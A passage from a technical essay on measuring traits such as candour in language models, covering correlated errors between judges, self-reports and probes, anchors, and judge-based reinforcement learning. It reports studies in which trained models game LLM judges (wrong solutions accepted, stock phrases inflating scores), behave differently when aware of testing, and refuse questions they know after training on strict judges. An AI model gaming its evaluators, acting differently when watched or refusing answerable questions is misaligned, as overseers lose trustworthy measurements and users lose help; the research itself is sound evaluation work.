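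The students' inexperience and similar training don't seem to explain the shared faults. Those that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them. Knight and Leveson conclude that voting may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless, and they limit this conclusion to the one problem they studied.

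Programs can fail together even if nobody makes the same mistake. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a separately written program fails on a particular input. Two such programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is

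P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average. Independence predicts only the first term, (E[θ])². Joint failures are therefore more common than independence predicts unless θ is the same for practically every input.

Methods that find the same cases hard can fail together far more often than independent methods would. Suppose each method of measuring candour errs half the time on a hard tenth of cases, independently of the others within that tenth, and never errs on the rest. Each method then has an overall error rate of 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. If the errors were independent across all cases, two methods would err together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. Instead, they both err in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of cases, ten times as many. The correlation between their errors is 0.47, so four such methods are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. A majority vote among three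 of them still errs on half of the hard cases, so it is no more accurate than one method.

Several methods of measuring candour could all misjudge the same hard case, each for a different reason. For example, an answer might praise the user's understanding and correct it only in a subordinate clause near the end. A judge might give too much weight to the praise, a phrase counter might miss the correction, and a probe might pick up mainly the friendly tone.

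Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a system would need if it must almost never fail. In their example, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and some inputs are harder than others, in a pattern they considered plausible. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varies, reaching that rate would take 17 programs. On inputs where more than half of all programs would fail, adding programs makes the vote more likely to fail.

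Difficulty does not fully explain the correlation between judges' errors, though. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. This preserved differences in how hard the items were for people but removed any other link between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. The rest of the correlation may come from items that are hard for language models but not for people, and from mistakes that the judges have all learned.

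Testing several programs can make their remaining errors more alike. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of 200 acceptance tests, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the broader trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Developers who tune a judge, a phrase counter and a probe on one set of labelled answers face the same risk. Each method improves, but any wrong labels train all three to make the same mistakes.

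### Agreement that rests on a shared assumption

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a scientific result robust if several methods that are at least partly independent agree on it. If m independent methods each fail with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ, which shrinks quickly as m grows. If scientists wrongly assume that their methods are independent, the robustness is illusory.

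His main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Some of these biologists were sympathetic to the idea and others were skeptical, which made the agreement look more convincing. Then M. J. Wade ran experiments with flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

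Wade went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, all of which worked against group selection. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, which leaves out the stronger source of selection. Wimsatt, citing Campbell and Fiske, describes the result as a kind of method bias. The shared method here was thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals.

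Measures of candour could share an assumption in the same way. Suppose a questionnaire, a judge's instructions and a probe's training examples all equate candour with willingness to contradict the user. A model that corrects false claims but never volunteers bad news might then score high on all three measures. Their agreement would be evidence that the model is willing to contradict users, which is only part of candour.

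Complete independence may be too strict a requirement, however. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, points out that many convincing scientific cases lack it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen particles moving in water and wondered whether some force peculiar to living things was the cause. He then saw the same motion in powdered minerals. Both experiments suspended particles in water, so a problem with the water could have misled him twice. The second experiment was still valuable because it ruled out living matter as the explanation.

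Schupbach proposes judging the diversity of methods by the rival explanations they can rule out. This suggests choosing each new test of candour to rule out a particular rival. For example, if a judge may be rewarding a phrase, people could rate the same answers with the phrase removed. If the ratings stay high, the phrase cannot explain them, though the people and the judge may share other errors.

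### What the scores cannot reveal

A researcher who has only the methods' scores can't find an error that all of them share. Afrin and Shihab prove this for panels of judges, and the argument applies to any set of methods. Take any quantity h that varies from case to case and averages zero. Add it to the trait and subtract it from every method's error:

x_j = T + e_j = (T + h) + (e_j − h)

The trait and the errors are now different, but every score stays the same, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two versions.

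Suppose a judge and a phrase counter both give model A a candour score of 7 and model B a score of 5. Both methods could be exactly right, or both could overrate A by two points and underrate B by two. They would agree perfectly in either case, but in the second, A's true score would be 5 and B's would be 7, so the ranking would be backwards.

Disagreement between methods reveals only errors they do not share. Under the assumptions behind the effective number, the average squared distance between a method's score and the mean score is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. Adding this to the variance of the average error gives exactly σ², the error variance of a single method. Each method's error variance therefore splits into a part that shows up as disagreement and a part that remains hidden in the average. For four methods with an error correlation of 0.5, the visible part is 37.5% and the hidden part is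 62.5%. If ρ is 1, the methods never disagree and averaging removes no error. Afrin and Shihab also prove a bound on how much of the hidden part a search for high-scoring answers can exploit.

Scores can still show that some of the methods share an error. The single-factor test on Contreras's data does this, but it only works if at least one method doesn't share the error. If the human raters had shared it too, the three methods would have appeared to agree.

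Researchers can also separate the trait from shared error by making further assumptions, such as the assumption in some factor models that the methods are uncorrelated, but they cannot confirm these assumptions from the scores alone. They can instead use an anchor, an outside measure of the trait, to estimate the errors of the other methods. In Wade's case, the beetle experiments were the anchor.

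### Why two anchors are better than one

Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of examples with trusted labels, which researchers can use to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. But anchors contain errors too. Suppose an anchor gives the score T + η, where η is its own error, with variance τ². A researcher who subtracts the anchor from each method's score gets

x_j − (T + η) = e_j − η

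Now every method's estimated error contains the same −η. If the anchor's errors are independent of the methods' errors, this adds τ² to every variance and every covariance, so the anchor's noise is indistinguishable from an error that all the methods share.

Suppose four methods have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the anchor is equally noisy. Each estimated error then has a variance of 2, and each pair has a covariance of 1, so the apparent correlation is 0.5. The four methods therefore look like only 1.6 independent ones. This matters for human ratings of traits, which were at best moderately reliable in Contreras's data. It probably matters less for the judge studies. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their reference labels, the average error correlation of their main panel rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

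An anchor that shares the methods' errors is worse. If η contains the same mistake as every e_j, the subtraction removes it, and the methods look more accurate than they are. This could happen when a judge model is used as an anchor for other judges.

A second anchor solves the problem of noise. The researcher estimates the errors of method j with one anchor and those of method k with the other, then calculates the covariance between the two estimates. If the anchors' errors, η₁ and η₂, are independent of the methods' errors, this is

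Cov(e_j − η₁, e_k − η₂) = Cov(e_j, e_k) + Cov(η₁, η₂)

If the anchors' errors are also independent of each other, the last term is zero and only the true covariance between the methods' errors remains, however noisy each anchor is.

The anchors should therefore be of different kinds. Two judge models used as anchors may share errors, which would keep the last term above zero and make the methods look more dependent than they are. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing an exact check with a judge that has no other part in the evaluation. For the student's question about sunspots, a program could check whether the answer gives a cycle of about eleven years, while people rate how clearly it corrects the student. The program may miss an unusual wording, and a friendly tone may sway the raters, but there is little reason for these errors to coincide.

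Most traits have few exact checks. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned anchors from different model families and found that their rankings of answers correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one anchor must be a poor measure of quality on open-ended prompts, which are also where candour and warmth usually appear. They confirmed the two-anchor calculation only in simulated data, where they knew the true errors.

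Anchors also give information only about the cases researchers apply them to. Even a perfect anchor would not reveal the errors that the judge and the phrase counter make on "I have to be honest with you" until a model says it. Developers therefore have to apply their anchors again to the trained model's answers. Only experiments that train on one method and track another can show how accurate the methods remain after training.

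## How training on a judge's scores moves several measures together

Most of the experiments that train a model on one measure and track another use a judge's scores as the reward. Many of them use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer only with the model's other answers to the same prompt.

### One training step

The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores each of them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the advantage of answer i as

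A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

where r_i is the answer's score, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a student who believes that sunspots increase every hundred years. The judge gives each answer 2 points, plus 4 if it corrects the figure and 2 if it includes the words "I have to be honest with you".

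| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the figure and uses the phrase | 8 | 1.34 |
| Corrects the figure without the phrase | 6 | 0.45 |
| Uses the phrase but corrects nothing | 4 | −0.45 |
| Does neither | 2 | −1.34 |

Training on this group makes corrections more common, as intended, but it also makes the phrase more common. The phrase has a larger effect later in training. Once every answer corrects the figure, two answers with the phrase might score 8 and two without it might score 6, so only the answers with the phrase have positive advantages. The gap in advantage between a correction with the phrase and one without it has also grown, from 0.89 to 2, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when scores are close together.

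The judge in this example never sees a questionnaire. Questionnaire scores can still change, because the model uses the same weights to answer users and to describe itself. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximation for the first training step that works for any score B one could compute for the model, such as its self-reported candour or a second judge's rating:

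ΔB ≈ η Σ A_i k_i

Here η is the size of the step, and k_i is how much B rises when the weights change to make answer i more likely. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so B stays the same if every answer has the same k_i. B rises if the answers the judge scores highly have a larger k_i than the others. If writing "I have to be honest with you" and agreeing with a statement about one's own honesty depend on some of the same weights, rewarding the phrase will raise the self-report too.

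A single reward can therefore raise judge ratings, self-reports and any internal measure built from similar judgments. The measures then agree because of that reward, and the correlation between their errors in the formula for shared error is higher.

### Checking the trained model with another judge

When an exact check exists, it can show whether a judge's rising scores reflect real improvement. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the smaller model's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a weaker judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. A typical wrong solution got every step right except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead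 of 41.

None of Wang's 12 combinations of model and judge raised average accuracy by more than four percentage points. When Wang replaced the judge with the correct answers as a control, the larger model gained about five points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain and stayed near 33%. The judges may therefore be why the smaller model's accuracy fell, but they are not why it failed to improve.

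Developers can rarely check candour exactly, so they would probably use a second judge. *How2Everything* (2026) reports such a comparison for models trained on how-to procedures. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 13.2 points with the training judge and by 9.2 points with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Olmo-3-7B-Think's score rose slightly more with GPT-5 (11.1) than with the training judge (10.6). These scores alone cannot distinguish real improvement from training that exploited preferences the judges share.

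Human ratings can help check the judges' preferences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small comparison in which the majority of four judge models preferred the trained model's answer in 63.3% of cases and the original model's in 13.3%. The majority of human raters preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of cases and the original's in 8.7%. People called more ties, but when they chose one answer, they favored the trained model's 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the judges. In this case, the judges were probably responding to something that people could also see.

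Liu, Yu and colleagues found a case where a second judge was badly wrong. They fine-tuned small judges on ratings from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, used the small judges to train other models, and scored those models with gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, gpt-oss-120b's scores eventually fell while the training reward kept rising, which exposed the problem. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b gave the trained models very high scores, even though the models had learned to mislead judges rather than write better answers.

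Since gpt-oss-120b had supplied the ratings for the small judges, its approval is not very surprising, although Liu, Yu and colleagues had instructed it to guard against answers designed to win high scores. GPT-4.1 had supplied none of those ratings, but it was also misled. On a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged, a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

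### Self-reports as a by-product and as training data

A questionnaire may offer no more protection than a second judge. In Contreras's comparison of finished models, self-reported responsiveness tracked judge ratings (0.53) more closely than human ratings (0.18). Training on judges' scores could explain this, but so could other things. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions agree with one another, and that a model's self-description predicts other models' behavior nearly as well as its own. It suggests that models have learned a common picture of AI assistants from text, which would not require a judge.

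Comparisons of models before and after training are more useful, but they usually cover several kinds of training at once. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared four models before and after instruction training. The models' questionnaire ratings of their own benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the answer scale. But standardized scores on the study's other measure of the same qualities rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero.

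In character training, by contrast, developers deliberately train a model on descriptions of its own character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave three open models 11 personas, including a sycophantic one and a candid one that tells hard truths. For each persona, they followed three steps:

1. They wrote about ten statements in the first person describing the persona.
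2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in the style of these statements, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
3. The model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on all of them.

A questionnaire given after this training partly tests recall. One statement for the humorous persona, about being comfortable joking about one's own imperfections, could appear almost unchanged in a personality inventory. Maiya and colleagues avoided self-reports for their main test. They told the model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and a judge inferred the choice from the model's replies. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. But the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the examples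 for the second step. If it has an unusual standard for supportive answers, that standard could affect both the training and the test.

Judge-based reinforcement learning can also target self-description directly. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) used GRPO with a judge to train models to answer in a more human-like way, on prompts that included questions about the model's own identity and existence. Answers to a later questionnaire on those subjects would largely repeat what the judge had rewarded.

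In both cases, developers can see from the training data that self-reports are no longer a separate check. The indirect route is easier to miss because the data may contain no self-descriptions.

Training does not always make self-reports less accurate. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to behave in a particular way could sometimes describe that behavior, though not reliably. *Strangers to Themselves* trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned to predict that behavior, but the training also changed it, so a prediction could be correct for the model before training but wrong for the model after it.

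### Twelve verdicts that decided a category

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined which of a judge's errors a model carries over to new questions. In 814 training runs, they taught two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" always earned 0.5, so answering was worthwhile only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

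Most of the judges were given no reference answer and estimated the probability that an answer was correct. When Yue and Vance accepted every answer that a judge rated above 0.5, too many wrong answers passed and the models hardly learned to abstain, so they also tried stricter thresholds. At the strictest, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted about 35% of the untrained model's answers. For Llama, this meant a threshold of 0.98, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had rated at 0.96.

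The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of the 12. After training, Llama refused 98% of the questions about 187 other former-state capitals that it had previously known, including Belgrade for Yugoslavia and Vienna for Austria-Hungary. It refused only 1% of the questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had changed its willingness to answer much more than its knowledge.

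Subtracting the group's average normally removes an error that affects all answers to a question equally. It did not here because the judge did not affect the reward for "I don't know". For example, if the model answers "Belgrade" six times and "I don't know" twice, the six answers score above the group's average when the judge accepts Belgrade, and the two refusals score above it when the judge rejects Belgrade.

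To test whether the 12 verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections on the training questions and changed only its verdicts on these 12 answers. The table shows how many of the known former-state capitals each model then refused.

| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

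The first row shows that a model trained with a strict grader gives fewer of these capitals, even if the grader accepts all 12 answers. The researchers repeated the test on Llama with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Refusals rose from 5% to 90% when they changed the 12 verdicts from accept to reject.

The trained models also exaggerated the judges' pattern. One judge, OLMo-2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained on its verdicts refused 89% of questions about former states and only 5% of those about present-day states.

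Errors about single answers carried over to new questions much less. When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the model tended to memorize it for that question. On training questions, judges accepted their own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. A preference about the form of an answer did spread. When a grader rewarded long answers, the trained models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A phrase such as "I have to be honest with you" is also a matter of form, so a judge's preference for it would probably spread too.

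### Why the usual checks missed the loss

The missing category did not show up in overall accuracy and abstention rates because the strict judges mostly changed which questions the models refused, not how many. Per 100 new questions, models trained with these judges refused 25.5 that they knew the answer to, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. The models trained with the strict judges refused more often on the kinds of question those judges accepted least and less often on some others, so the totals were nearly the same.

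The category was also a small part of the ordinary test. Only 11 of its 750 questions asked for former-state capitals that Llama had known, so refusing all of them would raise the abstention rate by 1.5 percentage points. In the test with the lenient grader, the models abstained on 6–8% of questions whether or not they had lost the category. To notice the loss, a developer would have had to count refusals separately for each kind of question.

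Using more judges did not help either. Yue and Vance trained models on the majority vote of five judges, with thresholds set so that the vote also accepted 35% of the untrained answers. The vote was better than any single member at telling right answers from wrong ones. But it still rejected 11 of the 12 former-state answers for Qwen and 10 for Llama, and after training, Qwen refused 85% of the known capitals and Llama refused 95%. The judges had largely rejected the same correct answers. Across the 750 training questions, which covered many subjects besides former states, when one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer, 76–88% of the time at least two of the other three did too. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two of the 12 answers for Qwen and four for Llama, but the researchers did not train on it.

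A second judge would have been a poor check on the finished model too. At the strictest threshold, each of the four judges rejected most of Llama's correct answers about former states, so a second judge would have marked most of the refused answers wrong.

These experiments measured refusals and correct answers to short factual questions, not candour or any other broad trait. The researchers tried one task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so it is still unknown whether the effect extends further. If it does, training on scores from a judge that underrates blunt corrections about health could make a model withhold them while barely changing its average candour score.

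### A preference carried by scores alone

Yue and Vance's models could connect the judge's verdicts with a recognizable kind of question. Kim and Choi studied a case with no such connection. They gave a judge a preference for an animal, such as elephants, and trained another model on the judge's scores for lists of invented words or numbers. The rules kept the animals' names out of the lists. The trained model saw no text written by the judge, and each score was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list.

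In the main experiment, the judge was a copy of the model being trained, with the preference added by instructions or fine-tuning. Kim and Choi paired each run with another that started from the same weights but had a judge with a different favorite animal. They compared how likely the two trained models were to name each animal when asked about their preferences, so any change that both judges caused would cancel out.

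Kim and Choi combined two models, two ways of adding the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 combinations, which they call cells. They excluded two cells because the starting model wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the trained model's preference moved toward the judge's, after a correction for the number of tests. They did not establish an effect in the other 29, though there may have been one.

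The judges' scores contained small traces of the preference. With invented words, the judges favored lists that shared letters with the animal's name. With numbers, mentioning an animal in the judge's instructions made the judge favor larger or smaller numbers. These traces affected the trained model only when making the favored lists more likely would also strengthen the preference. This condition is the match between A_i and k_i in the formula for one training step. In two cells, Kim and Choi removed the part of the reward that differed between the paired judges. The models changed as much as before overall, but the preference no longer transferred.

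The effects were small. A transfer of 0.035 on the study's scale, within the range of the 17 cells, means that the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the paired models. The models' written answers seldom changed. Kim and Choi tested sampled answers in 12 cells and found a shift toward the judge's animal in two, but neither shift remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A measure based on probabilities can therefore detect a change that a count of the model's choices misses.

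Kim and Choi also gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers and again had them score only lists of words or numbers. They then measured how likely the trained models were to describe themselves with these adjectives, for example when asked about their style of reply. Seven of 12 cells showed a reliable change at some point in training. At the end of training, six did, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it. The largest change was in Qwen3-1.7B, which described itself as harsher after training with a judge that preferred harshness.

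This is the clearest evidence that training on a judge's scores can change a model's self-reports even when the scores don't reward any self-description. Kim and Choi count some of these answers as behavior, but the questions are about the model's own manner, so the answers are self-reports. The study does not show whether the models became ruder to users. Even the choices implied by the self-reports changed by only about one percentage point.

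### Choosing judges

The animal preferences did not detectably transfer when the judge came from another model family. Kim and Choi found no established effect in any of the 46 valid cells that tested this. They also found none in 16 tests with larger judges, half of which came from the trained model's own family. These judges' scores still reflected the preference, but they favored different lists, which did not shift the trained model in the same way. Small effects could have gone undetected, but across all cells the effect was clearly weaker with a judge from another family than with a copy of the trained model.

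A developer should therefore avoid training a model with a copy or close relative of it. But choosing a judge from another company protects against only some shared preferences. Yue and Vance's four main judges came from four different developers, and all of them scored correct answers about former states too low. A judge from a different model family may avoid the accidental match between two models' weights that Kim and Choi studied but still have the preference about content that Yue and Vance studied, which many judges share.

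Better information did protect the category. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the models refused none of the known capitals in six runs. A judge that could see the reference answer also caused no loss at its usual threshold, but it did at a much stricter one. The researchers then replaced the judge with a rule that rewarded each model for giving the answer that at least 20 of 32 samples from its untrained version had agreed on. Models trained this way earned almost the same reward on new questions as models trained with the answer key (0.2 points less on a 100-point scale) and lost only 9–11% of the capitals.

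Traits rarely come with a reference answer, and a model's most common reply may be sycophantic, so neither solution would work directly for candour. Yue and Vance's advice on checking a judge is easier to adapt. They recommend collecting, before training, answers that the untrained model gives consistently or that an audit has found correct, and counting how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. For candour, people could identify good corrections on subjects such as health, schoolwork and creative writing, and a developer could look for subjects where the judge scores these corrections too low. The same test would help in choosing a second judge for the trained model, because a judge that undervalues the same corrections is a poor choice, whichever company built it.

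### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tracked self-report, judge ratings and behavior in the same model before and after judge-based training. Wang and Yue and Vance measured what judges accepted and what the models answered, but not how the models described themselves. Kim and Choi measured self-descriptions but not how the models treated users. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) comes closest. It examines one model's behavior, self-reports and internal activations after GRPO has trained it to follow constraints, but does not include judge ratings.

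Researchers could get the missing evidence on candour by using paired runs, as Kim and Choi did. They would train two copies of a model with judges that differ only in whether they give credit for "I have to be honest with you". Before and after training, they would give both copies a questionnaire in a separate conversation, have a second judge and human raters score the copies' answers, and count how often each copy corrects false claims that a program can check. If the copy rewarded for the phrase gained more on the questionnaire and with the second judge, but corrected no more false claims than the other copy, the extra agreement between those two measures would be an error that training had created. If it also corrected more false claims, rewarding the phrase would have made the model more candid.

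## How to state a convergence requirement for a trained model

Before testing a model for candour, developers should decide what kind of agreement would count as evidence of it, so that they can't pick whichever comparison looks best afterwards. Under a convergence requirement, they accept a claim about a trait only if several stated methods agree on it. If they use Campbell and Fiske's four criteria as the requirement, they can miss distortions caused by training, because the criteria use only correlations and training can distort every model's scores without changing any correlation.

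### What correlations leave out

Suppose a judge rates four models' candour at 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and the models correct 40%, 45%, 60% and 65% of users' false claims. The two measures correlate at 0.98. Developers then train all four models on the judge's scores, and every model learns a phrase that raises its rating by two points. The ratings rise to 6, 7, 8 and 9, the models correct as many claims as before, and the correlation is still 0.98. But a rating of 6 now corresponds to correcting 40% of false claims instead of 60%.

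In symbols, a score is

x = a + λT + e

where T is the trait, λ is its weight, e is the error and a is the average score of a model with T = 0. The phrase raises a by the same amount for every model, and adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the requirement that a measure work the same way in different groups or at different times. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) illustrates it with the questionnaire item "the child cries easily". In a study that follows children into adulthood, agreement with this item is a stronger sign of depression in a 19-year-old man than in a 6-year-old girl. Statisticians call this kind of change over time response shift (*Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data*, 2021). To compare averages over time, researchers need both the loading λ and the intercept a to stay the same,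 which is called scalar invariance, but they often don't check. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026) reviewed 597 variables that needed such evidence and found any test of invariance over time for 36%, and evidence of scalar invariance for only 16%.

Correlations can also fall sharply after successful training because, as Campbell and Fiske warned, they shrink when a group varies little on a trait. Two methods whose independent errors each have variance σ² correlate at Var(T) / (Var(T) + σ²). With a trait variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, the correlation is 0.67. If training makes every model highly candid and the trait variance falls to 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.17, although both methods are as accurate as before. Han and colleagues report that instruction training cut the variability of self-reports by 40% for the Big Five traits and 45% for self-regulation.

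### Measuring change in one model

A convergence requirement therefore also needs to compare a model with itself at different checkpoints, which are saved copies from different points in training. Developers can express the change on each method as

D = (score after − score before) / s

where s is the standard deviation of that method's scores across a group of models before training. Comparing a model with itself removes any error that stays constant, such as a judge's fondness for that model's usual tone. It does not remove errors that training creates.

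A change between two checkpoints may also be unrelated to the trait that developers trained. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) linked warmth training to more errors and more sycophancy. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control to that design. They fine-tuned models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, either rewritten in a warm tone or in their original wording. On a sycophancy test, Qwen3-8B's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 6.4% to 4.4% after the warm training and to 4.1% after the training on the original wording. Without the control, a researcher would probably have attributed the drop to warmth. Warm rewriting still did more damage than the original wording on some tasks, so the control doesn't fully rule out warmth as a cause.

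A suitable control for candour would be a copy of the model that receives the same amount of training on the same prompts, but with a reward unrelated to candour. Developers can then subtract the control's change from the trained model's change.

### An invented example with an untrained trait

The changes in this table are invented and expressed in standard deviations. The developer trained the model for candour and did nothing to its warmth.

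| | Self-report | Judge rating | Behavioral measure | Internal measure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Warmth | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

Suppose the rule has only a convergent part, which requires candour to rise on all four methods and by at least 0.5 on average. The model passes, but its self-reported warmth rose three quarters as much as its self-reported candour, and the judge's rating of its warmth rose two thirds as much as the judge's rating of its candour. The most likely explanation is that, whatever the trait, the model now describes itself more favorably and the judge rates its answers higher.

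Under a stricter convergence rule that required a rise of 0.5 on every method, the claim would fail on the behavioral and internal measures, but this would not show whether the training had failed or those two methods were poor. A developer who had only a questionnaire and a judge would see rises of 1.2 and 1.5, which agree well. Even then, the warmth scores would be cause for concern. Discriminant validity is useful after training because a large change in a trait that nobody trained is a warning about the measures.

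Subtracting the warmth row leaves an average gain in candour of 0.33. The subtraction is valid only if the rise in approval affected both traits equally and the model did not really become warmer. The result still includes any error specific to candour, such as credit for the words "I have to be honest with you".

A similar subtraction made a large difference in *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression assessment covering nine symptoms, five protocols and 560 participants. Scores for different symptoms under the same protocol correlated at 0.31. Subtracting each participant's average lowered that correlation to −0.07, but lowered the correlation between scores for the same symptom under different protocols only from 0.74 to 0.62. Most of the correlation between symptoms may therefore have come from differences in participants' overall scores. Part of the drop is arithmetic, though, because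 subtracting a person's average pushes the remaining correlations down.

Measuring one untrained trait is not enough to identify the cause of an alarm. When Han and colleagues prompted models to adopt a self-regulated persona, self-reported conscientiousness was a stronger sign of the persona than self-reported self-regulation, while agreeableness and openness fell. A general rise in approval should have raised agreeableness too, so the models were more likely describing a stereotype of a disciplined person. Developers should track several traits, including neutral ones such as verbosity and less flattering ones such as bluntness.

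### Reading agreement and disagreement

In the invented example, self-report and judge ratings rise a lot while behavior hardly changes. Training may have made the model sound more candid without changing what it does. But the behavioral task may also be unable to detect a change, for instance because the model already corrected nearly every false claim before training. Developers can test this by instructing the original model to be as candid as possible and checking whether its correction rate rises. If it does, the task can detect an increase in candor, and the small change in behavior after training counts against the claim that training made the model more candid.

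If behavior improves while self-report stays the same, the model may have become more candid without describing itself differently. It may also have learned to recognize the test. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which a judge concluded, from readings of the model's internals, that awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic did not report how strongly or in which direction this affected behavior, which is cheema's main complaint. To check candor, developers could place the same false claims in requests that closely resemble real use and compare the correction rates.

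An internal measure that fails to rise with the others is hard to interpret because the direction it uses may have stopped working. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions from early in a model's training could still steer the finished model, so trait directions can survive extensive further training. But a direction that steers well may still measure the trait poorly. Developers can test this by running the same texts, labelled by people as candid or sycophantic, through both checkpoints. If the direction separates the two kinds equally well in both, the flat reading is evidence that the trained model's answers have not become more candid in the way the direction captures. If it doesn't, developers should set the reading aside.

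Methods can also give different results after training meant to reverse an earlier change. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful. They then fine-tuned the same models on the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge's ratings of harmfulness averaged 0.71 after the first round and 0.43 after the second. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell much further, from 0.62 to 0.14.

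Neither round trained the models to describe themselves, so the study shows that self-reports can follow a real change in behavior. Self-reports and judge ratings correlated at 0.79 across all 15 versions, including some that the researchers had fine-tuned on computer code. But that correlation does not show that self-reports had recovered further than behavior, which happened mainly in the two smaller models. A model's self-description may be easier to repair than its behavior. The scoring could also explain the gap. The researchers kept only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt, so a model that gives one very harmful answer in ten gets the same score as one that gives ten. Averaging all ten answers would help decide between these explanations.

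If candour rises on every method and the untrained traits stay flat, either the model has become more candid or the methods share an error specific to candour. To tell which, people could rate the new answers with suspicious phrases removed, or developers could apply an anchor. If warmth also rises, including on the behavioral measure, a general rise in approval is a poor explanation for the results. The two traits may be linked, or any further training on those prompts might have had the same effect. The control checkpoint would show whether it did.

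### Thresholds and poor methods

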